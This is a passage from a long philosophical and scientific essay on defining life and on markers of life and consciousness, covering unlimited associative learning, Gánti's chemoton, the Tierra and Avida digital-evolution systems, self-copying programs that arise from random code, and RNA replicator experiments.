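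On their view, scientists can still use "life" with a small l for things that resemble Life. Which resemblances matter depends on the scientists' interests and preferences. One astrobiologist can look for metabolism and another for evolution. If they find something on Mars that has only one of the two, there is no fact about whether it is alive.

The proposal treats Life as an individual, so nobody has to generalise from one example. However, it also means that unlimited heredity can't serve as a marker, because membership depends on descent. A Martian organism with a long genome would not belong to Life unless it shared our ancestor, and a descendant of that ancestor would belong even if it had lost its DNA. Any cells that existed before the last common ancestor would also fall outside Life as Mariscal and Doolittle define it, although the transition from chemistry to life would have happened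 among them or earlier.

Nothing similar seems to work for consciousness. If it evolved three times, as Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture, conscious animals do not form one complete lineage. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses would have lacked it, and so would some of that ancestor's descendants, such as sea slugs. One could instead name three lineages, but only after working out which animals are conscious. It is also much harder to accept that preference should settle which animals count as conscious, because an octopus in pain would be in pain whether or not anyone cared how it resembled a human.

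### What surveys of definitions have found

In 2011 Edward Trifonov collected 123 definitions of life to look for a definition they could agree on. He counted the words in them and sorted the defining terms into nine groups, including energy, matter, environment, reproduction and evolution. He concluded that reproduction and evolution were enough for a short and inclusive definition: "Life is self-reproduction with variations." *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026) notes that this covers far more than biological life.

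Word counts show which features people mention when they define life, but not which they consider sufficient for it. Someone who defines life as "metabolism and reproduction" adds one to the count for reproduction, but would not agree that a thing is alive merely because it reproduces. Combining popular words can therefore produce a definition that few of the people who wrote the original definitions would accept.

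The Stanford Encyclopedia compares Trifonov's groups with those from two other surveys. Like Trifonov, Popa worked from experts' definitions, in 2004. In 2019 Malaterre and Chartier used software to analyse 30,000 articles from journals that publish biology, and found five broad themes: matter and energy, structure, interaction with the environment, evolution, and information. The three sets of categories roughly overlap, but each has some that the others lack, and according to the encyclopedia there is no sign of a coming consensus.

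For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) gathered definitions of life from experts in different fields, used large language models to compare their meanings, and plotted them on a map with similar definitions grouped together. They interpret the result as a continuous landscape of views rather than two camps. Some definitions emphasised self-maintenance or reproduction, while a few made life depend on an observer's perception. The map does not show that nature lacks a sharp boundary between living and non-living things. Because it measures similarity of meaning, it can also place two definitions close together even if they disagree about viruses, as they might if only one includes the word "self-sustaining". *Defining Life* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, 2026) presents a discussion among 33 contributors as valuable in itself and does not reduce it to a single position.

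The same caution applies to the hallmarks of consciousness, which Bronfman and colleagues also took from a survey of other people's work. A capacity may appear often in this work because it is easy to study, or because it usually accompanies consciousness in people. To find out whether theorists agree that the hallmarks are sufficient, someone would have to ask them whether any animal with all eight is conscious.

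### Working definitions

Leonardo Bich and Sara Green defend definitions of life by arguing that working definitions guide experiments. Most biologists can work without a definition of life. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* points out that they do fruitful research even on viruses without deciding whether viruses are alive. But engineers designing a probe to search for life on another planet have to decide what it should detect.

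The Viking landers' search for life on Mars in 1976 shows how much can depend on that decision. One of their experiments for detecting microbial metabolism, the Labeled Release experiment, gave a positive result. The head of the biology team later wrote that, without the other instruments, scientists would almost certainly have taken this as presumptive evidence of life. But a gas chromatograph mass spectrometer found no organic molecules in the soil. It was not designed to detect life, but scientists came to use it as a test based on a biochemical definition of life. Cleland and Chyba sum up the reasoning as "no (detected) organics, no life". Later work suggested that the instrument could have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

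Viking supports Bich and Green, because nobody could have chosen the experiments without some idea of life. It also shows why Cleland is wary, because a working definition that researchers never stated or examined influenced how they read the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she recommends tentative criteria in place of definitions, so that scientists don't overlook unfamiliar forms of life. In practice this is fairly close to what Bich and Green want, provided researchers treat their working definitions as open to revision. Benner suggests watching which definitions scientists rely on when they design missions, since these may differ from the ones they profess.

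Researchers still work this way. *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* takes a set of abstract, information-based signs of life and looks for them in lifelike cellular automata, simple mathematical systems in which cells on a grid change according to fixed rules. Researchers can do this without agreeing on whether anything in such a system would be alive.

UAL can guide experiments in the same way, and the results would be worth having even if UAL had no connection with consciousness. But astrobiologists who doubt one instrument can send a better one, and with luck they may eventually examine a Martian cell under a microscope. Psychologists can check a test of consciousness against what people report, but they have no such report when they apply the test to a bee.

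### Agreement on sufficient conditions

A marker might avoid most of these disputes because it requires agreement only on sufficient conditions, and Irvine thinks researchers can usually reach that agreement. *The Meaning of ‘Life’* (2025) expresses doubt that any set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for life, but leaves open that some are sufficient without being necessary.

For life, this is a good reply to Machery. The definitions he cites conflict over odd cases, such as artificial programs and early chemical systems, and he accepts that any scientific definition would include dogs, fish and plants. Researchers could therefore choose conditions strict enough that everything meeting them is alive on every serious definition.

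Agreement is harder to reach about consciousness. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, Gottlieb examines Birch's plan to study consciousness in invertebrates without assuming much theory. The plan works only if supporters of different theories all accept the marker, unlimited associative learning (UAL), as evidence of consciousness. Gottlieb argues that UAL clearly counts as evidence on only a few theories, so the approach depends on theory more than it appears to. Higher-order theorists, for instance, do not accept that the hallmarks are enough.

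The difference comes partly from which cases are obvious. Biologists all agree that elephants and oak trees are alive, though the two are very different. The cases of consciousness that all theorists accept are mostly human, and a waking adult has language, a cortex and thoughts about their own thoughts, as well as the eight hallmarks. Theorists who agree that such a person is conscious can still disagree about which of these features matter, and so about whether the bee is conscious.

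### Clusters, clutters and mechanisms

Halina and colleagues think this problem will remain until supporters of UAL commit to a view of the mechanisms behind consciousness. Without one, they argue, supporters cannot use UAL to settle important edge cases or to distinguish a "cluster" of properties sufficient for consciousness from a "clutter".

The eight hallmarks may go together because one mechanism produces them, or some may be on the list only because humans happen to have them. In measles, for example, fever, cough and a rash occur together because one virus causes all three. If a doctor's list also included brown hair, because the first few patients happened to have it, the list would still pick out people with measles. But the virus doesn't cause brown hair, so the doctor would miss every blond patient.

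Philosophers of life have made a similar demand. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* argues that a list of properties drawn from a single example of life can't show which of them belong to life in general, so researchers have to find a principle that explains why those properties occur together in living systems.

Suppose that of the eight hallmarks only global broadcast matters for consciousness, and the other seven merely accompany it. UAL would still be a valid marker, because an animal with UAL would have all eight. But a clutter makes it hard to know that the marker is valid. If nobody can say which hallmark matters or how it works, nobody can be sure that a bee's version of it, in a brain very unlike ours, has the same function.

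Edge cases pose a different problem. Birch and colleagues deliberately leave open whether an animal with only part of UAL is conscious. The pond snail *Lymnaea*, which is capable of second-order conditioning, may be such an animal. But to work outwards from the clear cases, they will need to explain what the missing abilities contribute. If consciousness depends on a mechanism that the snail has, failing a test of trace conditioning does not count against its being conscious, but if the snail lacks that mechanism, second-order conditioning does not make it conscious.

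Halina and colleagues' demand may be too strong in one respect, because people can find good evidence of a cluster before they know its cause. Doctors recognised measles long before anyone knew about viruses. If Birch and colleagues' predictions about development, brain damage and unseen stimuli held, they would support a connection between UAL and consciousness even without a theory of mechanism. But doctors have also mistaken several diseases for one, and without a theory of mechanism researchers could make the same mistake about animals.

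Gánti had a mechanism for life. The chemoton's linked reactions explain why growth, metabolism and information storage cluster together in his model. They also gave him grounds for judging edge cases, such as viruses and bubbles without a template. This precedent is therefore much closer to what Halina and colleagues recommend than to the 2020 version of UAL, which includes little about mechanism.

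But the chemoton does not connect unlimited heredity with the rest of the cluster. Its chemistry depends on how many monomers the template takes up, since each one releases a molecule that the membrane needs. If the template has two kinds of monomer, their order does not affect whether the membrane is completed, yet all the variety that makes heredity unlimited lies in that order. Gánti's mechanism thus explains why a chemoton needs a template, but not why anything with unlimited heredity would have to be alive.

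The chemoton's mechanism also did not settle what life is, since someone can accept every reaction in it and still think that viruses are alive. Molecular theory convinced people that water is H2O because it explained the behaviour of many substances, whereas the chemoton is a model of one possible system that nobody has yet built.

Supporters of UAL have also proposed mechanisms. In replies to commentaries on the 2020 paper, they presented a minimal architecture meant to connect the listed capacities, and in 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg linked UAL to the global workspace. These proposals could explain why the hallmarks occur together, as the chemoton does for its own cluster of properties. But they face a difficulty that Gánti did not. There would be little point in asking whether an artificial chemoton that took in nutrients, grew and divided really metabolised, but people would still ask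 whether an artificial UAL network felt anything, even if it learned everything a bee can learn.

To answer them, a researcher would need a theory that connects the mechanism with experience. Someone who accepts the global workspace theory, for example, could examine the snail's nervous system for a workspace and decide whether the snail is conscious, but people who reject the theory would have no reason to accept that conclusion.

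## The claim that digital organisms are alive

An artificial chemoton would at least be made of chemicals. Supporters of strong artificial life make the bolder claim that some programs running on a computer are alive. These programs copy themselves, mutate and evolve, so they seem to have unlimited heredity, the supposed marker of life. If they do have it but are not alive, the marker is unreliable, or is reliable only for things made of molecules.

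### Life as a matter of form

The computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the phrase "artificial life". In *Studying Artificial Life with Cellular Automata*, Langton (1986) notes that life emerges from the interactions of nonliving molecules. He asks whether it could also emerge from artificial molecules, meaning patterns that move about on the grid of a cellular automaton. He takes the possibility seriously because such patterns can do many of the jobs of the main biological molecules.

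His argument depends on an assumption he stated in 1989, that an organism's "logical form" can be separated from its material and that being alive is a property of the form (quoted in the lecture notes *the logical mechanisms of life*). Similarly, two people can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces or by post, because only the positions and moves matter.

The view that digital organisms are alive has some appeal, because being alive depends on how atoms are organised. A rabbit stays alive while most of its atoms are replaced, and it has nearly the same atoms just after its death as just before. But it doesn't follow that any material will do, just as being able to build a bridge of stone or steel doesn't mean we could build one of steam.

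The biologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, though he doubts that people will ever agree on a definition that covers more than carbon-based life. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes simulation, in which the data represent something else, such as a population of mosquitoes, from what he calls instantiation, in which they don't. In his view, evolution is really happening in a computer if a program copies itself, its copies vary, and some leave more descendants than others.

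### How Tierra works

Ray's own example is Tierra, an imaginary computer that runs as a program on a real one. It has 32 kinds of instruction, and its memory, which Ray calls the soup, has room for 60,000 instructions. To test the system, Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions by hand and put one copy into the soup.

This ancestor searches the memory for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length. It then reserves a block of that size and copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time. Finally, it executes an instruction to divide, and the copy receives its own processor. The process takes 839 steps the first time and 813 each time after that.

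All the programs share the memory, and Tierra gives each a small slice of processing time in turn. A program can write only in its own blocks, a rule that Ray compares to a cell membrane, but it can read and run the code in other programs' blocks.

When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, so the reaper usually removes the oldest first. Programs whose instructions produce errors move towards the front, so they tend to be removed sooner.

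Tierra is also designed to introduce errors. It flips one bit somewhere in the memory for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At the copying rate, between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains an error. Nothing in Tierra scores the programs or chooses which ones reproduce. A program leaves many descendants if it copies itself quickly and stays away from the front of the reaper's queue.

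### What evolved in Tierra

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind arose when a single flipped bit changed the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could run the one in a neighbour's memory. Programs that resisted or exploited the parasites then evolved.

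| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself unaided |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Can persist alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captures the processor of a parasite that runs its code, which then copies the hyper-parasite |
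| Social program | 61 | Can copy itself only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between two social programs and captures the processor as it passes from one to the other |

Ray wrote none of these programs except the ancestor. But he did make the rule that lets programs run each other's code, and parasites could not have evolved without that rule.

The programs also became more efficient. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that when conditions favoured small programs, one evolved that was 22 instructions long and copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. In another run, a program of 36 instructions evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, so it didn't have to check after every instruction whether it had finished. Human programmers use the same technique, called unrolling the loop.

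### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processing time for solving logic problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution can produce a feature that works only when many parts are in place.

The researchers started each population with a program of 50 instructions that could copy itself but could not compute any logic functions. Programs took in strings of 32 bits, and if a program put out the right answer for one of nine logic functions, it ran faster from then on. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida has only one logical instruction, which gives a 0 where both strings have a 1 and a 1 everywhere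 else. A program must use it at least five times to compute EQU, with other instructions in between to move the bits around. The shortest program the researchers could write to compute EQU had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The first programs to compute it were 49 to 356 instructions long. Lenski and colleagues disabled one instruction at a time and found that EQU depended on 17 to 43 of them, with a median of 28.

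In one population they followed closely, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, in a program of 60 instructions. EQU stopped working if they disabled any one of 35 of those instructions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so in this case the evolution of EQU had depended on a harmful mutation.

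In 36 further environments, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, including at least one in every environment, so no particular simpler function was essential. But they concluded that complex functions evolve from simpler ones provided selection also favours the simpler ones. This is good evidence that evolution in a computer can produce complicated machinery that nobody designed, although the researchers decided which nine functions to reward.

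### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that a person wrote, so a critic can say that their makers supplied the heredity. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began instead with a soup of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. They treated each string as a program in a very simple language, in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran them as one program that could overwrite itself, and cut them apart again, without rewarding any result.

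In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover mainly by compressing the soup's contents, since repeated strings compress far better than random ones.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether the first self-copiers were there from the start by luck. They stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found that self-copiers had taken over in only three. When they planted a self-copying program at the start, it took over within 128 rounds 22 per cent of the time, which means that many self-copiers must perish before they spread. Self-copiers also took over in about half of the runs with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings. The researchers concluded that self-copying arises mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other. They treat its appearance as the transition from "pre-life" to "life".

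Self-copying also arose in versions of another language, Forth, and in the machine code of a real processor, the Z80. It did not arise in the language SUBLEQ, where the shortest hand-written self-copier was 60 bytes long, or in a SUBLEQ variant where 25 bytes were enough for one.

Earlier work had also produced self-replicators. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that Koza had found self-replicating programs by random search. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the 2024 soup with Barricelli's earlier system, in which self-copying structures also emerged from simple interacting elements without anyone designing them.

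Some of the same researchers later revised their explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that could recognise a single self-copying program, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. On average they tested 5 million programs in the soup before the first self-copier appeared. When they drew random strings instead, they needed 29 million. Making half the bytes instructions reduced this to 450,000, and also favouring one byte that helps a program find the right place for its copy reduced it to 94,000.

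Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copiers in this language, though a self-copier still needs it to spread. The results also depend heavily on choices that people make. A different mix of bytes changed the waiting time about three hundredfold, and no self-copiers appeared in SUBLEQ. So the experiments show that heredity can arise without a designed ancestor, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is to arise in chemistry.

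In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave the programs a task besides copying themselves. They spread 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes over 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated its niche's polynomial correctly was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

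The first self-copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for a chain of copying instructions, each of which moved a little of the program. They had no room for anything else, so the number of polynomials solved fell as they spread. Later, they were replaced by a kind that copied a whole block of memory with a single instruction. That instruction needs only a few bytes to set up, and the number of polynomials solved rose again.

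### Do digital organisms have unlimited heredity?

By a simple count of possible sequences, digital organisms have unlimited heredity. There are 32⁸⁰ (about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰) possible Tierra programs of the same length as Tierra's ancestor program, and 26⁵⁰ (about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰) possible Avida programs of the same length as Avida's.

This count is too high. Enzymes copy nearly any DNA sequence, but most random programs cannot copy themselves, so they leave no offspring to inherit anything. A fairer count would include only the sequences that get copied.

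Tierra probably still passes the test for unlimited heredity. Ray collected more than 29,000 different self-replicating programs in several days, while a soup full of ancestors holds only about 375 programs. The possible types therefore outnumber the population, as Zachar and Szathmáry require. Szathmáry's stricter standard compares the number of possible types with the number of individuals that ever exist. Ray mentions a run of fifteen billion instructions, which would have allowed only about 100 million births even if every program had copied itself in 146 steps. If just six instructions in a program could vary without spoiling the copying, there would be 32⁶, or more than a billion, types.

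The two kinds of self-copier that Cicala and colleagues describe illustrate the difference between limited and unlimited heredity. The early kind can change only slightly before it loses the ability to copy itself. If the later kind needs eight bytes for copying, the other 24 could in principle hold any of about 6 × 10⁵⁷ sequences, though some of these would interfere with the copying.

### Why the runs stall

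Digital evolution often runs out of novelty, even with so many possible types. When Ray favoured small programs, each run reached a minimum length and stayed there however long he let it continue. One run stopped at 22 instructions, and others at 27 and 30. In the runs that stopped at 27 and 30, every small change made the programs worse, although a better program was possible.

When Ray favoured neither small nor large programs, lengths stayed in the eighties for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800. The dominant length kept changing within that range, but the communities did not settle at much larger or smaller sizes. Two communities died out after their programs had grown much longer. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew, and he suspects that few of the longer ones could still be copied accurately, which is the problem Eigen's error threshold describes.

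The environment also affects which sequences are useful. In Tierra, programs have only processing time, memory and one another to exploit. In Avida, a program that can perform all nine rewarded functions gains nothing from evolving another. The number of possible sequences does not show how many are useful, or whether a lineage can reach them through intermediate programs that can each survive.

Cicala and colleagues show how much this last condition matters. Populations that evolved alone on a single complex polynomial consistently failed to progress, even with rewards for partial success. Complex solutions emerged reliably only when many niches had different polynomials and programs occasionally paired with programs from other niches, so that a solution to an easy problem could become the starting point for a harder one. Unlimited heredity in the combinatorial sense therefore doesn't guarantee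 open-ended evolution. Since Ray requires open-ended evolution for life, one could accept his definition and still doubt that Tierra meets it.

### Simulation or the real thing?

Other critics would not call these programs alive even if they evolved forever. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguishes a simulation from a realisation. According to the web entry *simulation*, he thinks a simulation maps a system's observable features onto symbols, while a realisation is a functional replacement judged by how well it works. A computer model of a heart is a simulation, and an artificial heart that pumps blood is a realisation. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee places Tierra among models of life and evolution that disregard elementary physical laws altogether.

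Ray can reply that Tierra is not a model of anything. When a program copies itself, there really are two programs, and the second really does inherit the first one's mutations. This seems right about heredity and selection, but it is less convincing about the rest of the organism. Tierra's "membrane" is a rule about which programs may write to which parts of memory, and its "energy" is processor time. Ray himself assures readers that the programs can't escape because they are "nothing more than data on a real computer".

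The philosopher Elliott Sober starts from functionalism, the view that something is a pain or a belief because of the job it does, not what it is made of. He accepts that living processes can also occur in many materials. Cows and spiders, for example, digest food in very different ways. But a program that models a cow's stomach doesn't break down any grass. A process can therefore be independent of any particular material without being something a computer does by calculating.

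The best reply to Sober is that computers can carry out some processes, not just simulate them. A computer that plays chess, for example, is really playing chess. Lenski and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and competition. Programs can have all three, so evolution is more like chess than like digestion, which a computer can only simulate. Sober's point still counts against anyone who thinks that being alive also requires digestion or something like it.

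The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts that people might make a living thing from unfamiliar materials, as long as it had the right physical effects on the world. He argues that a purely virtual organism is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot, because it is just a set of symbols that we can interpret as alive.

Ray has a partial answer, because some of the symbols in Tierra do not depend on us for their meaning. The ancestor marks its end with a pattern. In one run, programs evolved that had no such mark and used a pattern in their middle instead. They measured the distance from the beginning to the middle and doubled it to get their length. The pattern "means" the middle because of what the program does with it. But Ray concedes that nothing connects the Tierran world to the physical world, and Harnad requires such a connection.

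The philosopher Margaret Boden regards metabolism as essential to life and distinguishes three senses of "metabolism". The weakest requires only that a thing depend on energy, so a program could have a metabolism in this sense. Many programs crudely simulate metabolism in the second sense. In the strongest sense, a living thing manages its own energy through a fairly complex set of exchanges to build and maintain its body. No program does this, because the computer's power supply keeps the memory intact whatever the program does.

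Calling processing time "energy" does not answer this objection, and neither does penalizing slow programs, though Cicala and colleagues call the penalty a metabolic cost. A defender of digital life would do better to deny that life requires metabolism in Boden's strongest sense and argue, as Ray does, that evolution is the fundamental process of life. The dispute is then between Gánti and those who define life by evolution. Gánti would not call Tierra's programs alive however long their genomes became. NASA's definition is about evolution, but it applies only to a "chemical system".

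### The precedent for conscious machines

Ray built a system to meet an evolutionary criterion of life, and it met the criterion at least in part. Biologists do not seem to have been persuaded. There appears to be no poll of their views, but people who worked on the question were cautious. *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999), a thesis about a system related to Tierra, says that there is no adequate definition of life and concentrates its experiments on open-ended evolution instead. Sixteen years after Ray's paper, Chu and Ho (2007) wrote in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* that there was "no convincing example" of a living system in a computer, but that nobody had a hard argument against the possibility either.

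A similar dispute could arise over consciousness if an engineer built a program with all five elements of unlimited associative learning (UAL). People who think the program might be conscious and people who doubt it could both appeal to the history of digital life.

The doubters can say that heredity is a good sign of a metabolism and a body in organisms, where the three occur together. In Tierra, Ray programmed the heredity, and the power came from the computer's electricity supply. A programmer might likewise program flexible learning without whatever accompanies it in a bee. Birch and colleagues allow for this, since they claim that their hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness only in living organisms. But the doubters cannot conclude that the program feels nothing, because if the marker doesn't apply to programs, it isn't evidence either way.

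Those who think the program might be conscious can reply that critics might keep adding requirements as programs meet the old ones, and that biologists' reluctance to call Tierra alive is no evidence about minds. Metabolism may be like a storm, which makes nothing wet when a computer simulates it, while consciousness may be like addition, which a computer really does when it simulates it. But they have to show that consciousness is like addition, and they can't do so by pointing to digital life. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* describes the belief that computation can be enough for life as a matter of faith, and many people would say the same about computation and consciousness.

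It also matters less what we call Tierra's programs. As with viruses, people who agree on all the facts may disagree only about how to use the word "alive", and Ray came to see the question as semantic. Whether the learning program feels anything does not seem to be a question about words, and reading its code might not answer it.

Ray changed his approach after he imagined a machine that could join as an equal in a debate about what life is. It would neither replicate nor evolve, yet he felt unable to deny that the process inside it was alive. He proposed a long list of properties typical of life, including evolution, flocking and consciousness, and suggested asking, for each property, whether a system has a genuine instance of it. On this approach, Tierra's programs genuinely evolve, whether or not they have the other properties. A program that learns that a good sign has become a bad one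 has also genuinely learned something, but calling it conscious requires a further argument.

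## Does unlimited heredity require a living system?

The programs in Tierra are weak evidence against the marker, because a living person wrote the first of them. A strand of RNA that copied itself in a pond before cells existed would be a much more serious problem for the marker. Nobody can go back to look for one, but biochemists have been evolving RNA in test tubes since the 1960s. In 2026, one group reported a short RNA that can make both strands it would need to copy itself. These experiments give some idea of how much help such an RNA needs and whether that help has to come from living things.

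### Three claims about heredity and life

Someone who says that life and unlimited heredity go together might mean any of three things:

- Unlimited heredity cannot arise without life.
- Life cannot exist without unlimited heredity.
- Life and unlimited heredity began at the same time.

Unlimited heredity can serve as a marker of life as long as it cannot arise without life. Its first appearance then gives a latest date for the origin of life. It would date that origin closely only if the two began at about the same time. If unlimited heredity came before life, the marker would fail, because researchers relying on it would date life to a time before it existed.

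If life and unlimited heredity each required the other, they would have begun together. But an argument that unlimited heredity requires life does not help show that life requires unlimited heredity.

### Original and derived implementations

Many biologists deny that viruses are alive, yet a virus can have a long and variable genome. Birch and colleagues reply that a virus needs a living host to copy its genome, so viruses could not exist in a world without hosts. They call a virus's heredity derived, whereas a bacterium's is an original implementation because it did not depend on anything else that already had unlimited heredity.

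They treat computer viruses in the same way. A computer virus copies a long string of digits, which could take a vast number of forms. But a person designed it, and such programs could not exist in any world before living things did.

This defence limits what the marker can show. Suppose a probe returned from one of Saturn's moons with a particle that had a long genome. On Birch and colleagues' account, the genome would show that life existed, or had existed, somewhere, but the particle might be the local equivalent of a virus. To find out whether it was alive, biologists would have to ask whether it could copy itself without a host.

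The defence would also be too convenient if it let people dismiss every awkward case as derived, since any replicator made in a laboratory has living chemists in its history. But Birch and colleagues count heredity as derived only if it would be impossible had the original kind never existed. RNA made by a chemist therefore has derived heredity only if nothing in a lifeless world could have done what the chemist did.

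The only thing Birch and colleagues say about RNA without a host is that a long self-copying strand in an unstructured chemical soup would be "ephemeral". They define unlimited heredity as the capacity to form lineages of open-ended length that vary in open-ended ways, so a strand whose descendants soon died out would not have it, however many sequences were possible. Szathmáry's definition is easier to meet because it only compares the number of possible types with the number of individuals. Chemists would have to determine whether the strand's descendants would in fact die out.

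### RNA that borrows proteins from cells

The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his group carried out the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1967. *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system* describes how they took the RNA genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and supplied it with replicase, the protein that copies it. They repeatedly transferred some of the RNA to fresh materials, and over many transfers the RNA became smaller.

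In nature the virus needs genes for its replicase and its coat. In a tube that already contains replicase, a strand without those genes can still be copied, and copying it takes less time, so the RNA evolved by losing information.

In more recent experiments, the RNA carries the instructions for its own replicase. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, started with a single type of RNA that encodes the main part of the Qβ replicase. They put it into tiny water droplets in oil, together with the protein-making machinery of *E. coli*. The machinery used the RNA to make replicase, which then copied the RNA. After five hours at 37 °C, the researchers diluted the droplets fivefold with new ones that held fresh machinery but no RNA, and stirred them so that they merged and split. They had repeated this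 cycle for 120 rounds in earlier work and now continued to 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours.

The 240 fivefold dilutions reduced the original RNA by a factor of about 10¹⁶⁸, so the RNA at the end consisted entirely of new copies. It had diversified into three lineages of "host" RNA, which encoded a replicase, and two lineages of parasites, which had lost the gene and relied on the hosts. The lineages' shares of the population fluctuated widely for most of the experiment, then became fairly steady over roughly the last 50 rounds. One host's replicase could copy all five lineages. One parasite depended on that host alone, while the other could use all three. Two more runs, both started from the population at round 76, also produced several coexisting lineages, with different mutations.

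The five lineages may have been slightly less stable together than this suggests. When Mizuuchi and colleagues put one representative of each into fresh droplets in equal amounts, one of the hosts soon disappeared. The other four lineages lasted at least 22 rounds.

*Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* describes a related experiment with two RNAs that depend on each other. One encodes the replicase, and the other encodes an enzyme that makes one of the building blocks of RNA. During the experiment, the two genes became linked, much as genes are on a chromosome. The RNA with the replicase gene is 2,041 units long, so there are about 10¹²²⁹ possible sequences of its length.

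These RNAs have unlimited heredity by any count of possible types, and they are not alive by Gánti's criteria. But they cannot make proteins without the *E. coli* machinery, which only living cells produce. Birch and colleagues can accept them for the same reason they can accept viruses.

### RNA that copies RNA

A ribozyme is an RNA strand that works as an enzyme. A ribozyme that could copy RNA, including its own sequence, would do so without proteins. Gerald Joyce's group at the Salk Institute in California has worked for many years towards making one by directed evolution, in which experimenters repeatedly select the strands that perform best and make more of them.

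Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, used two copying ribozymes to evolve a third, the hammerhead, which cuts RNA and is about 34 units long. In each round, a copying ribozyme made the hammerhead's complementary strand, then used that strand to make new hammerheads. The researchers kept only the hammerheads that could still cut. They repeated this eight times with each copying ribozyme.

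The older copying ribozyme copied 81.4 per cent of units correctly over the two steps, and the newer one copied 89.1 per cent correctly. Twelve of the hammerhead's units are essential. If errors fell evenly and all twelve had to be copied, about 8 per cent of the older ribozyme's copies would keep all twelve, compared with 25 per cent of the newer one's. With the older ribozyme, most hammerheads had more than ten mutations by the sixth round and had almost lost the ability to cut by the eighth. With the newer one, they averaged fewer than five mutations after eight rounds and could still cut. By then, new variants that were slightly worse at cutting but much easier to copy had taken over.

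This demonstrates the error threshold in real molecules and shows that RNA can copy RNA well enough for selection to improve it. But the copying ribozyme did not copy itself, and the hammerhead did not become another kind of ribozyme. In the Salk Institute's *Modeling the origins of life*, Horning says the group still hopes to find out how early life could "ratchet up its own complexity."

Philipp Holliger's group in Cambridge has worked on a different obstacle. When a ribozyme copies a strand, the copy sticks to the original. Heat can separate them, but they rejoin within seconds or minutes, while copying takes hours or days. In *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025) solved this with three-unit building blocks called triplets. They separated the strands with mild acid at 80 °C, neutralised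 the acid and froze the mixture to −7 °C. Freezing concentrated the RNA more than 200-fold in the liquid between the ice crystals. Triplets attached along the separated strands and kept them apart until the ribozyme could join the triplets together.

In one series, the researchers supplied all 64 possible triplets and ran 73 cycles. Although dilution had reduced the original mixture more than 250,000-fold, RNAs up to 60 units long accumulated, even in a tube that started with no template. Many of the new RNAs matched stretches of the ribozyme, which had evidently been copying pieces of itself. It could multiply a 29-unit fragment of itself by up to 1.26 times per cycle. In another series, which began with random templates and used short starter strands, shorter RNAs gradually replaced the full-length ones, as in Spiegelman's experiment.

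The ribozyme in this work was too large to copy as a whole. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a smaller one. They searched about 12 trillion random sequences and, after 18 rounds of selection, arrived at QT45, which has 45 units, compared with 150 to 300 in earlier copying ribozymes.

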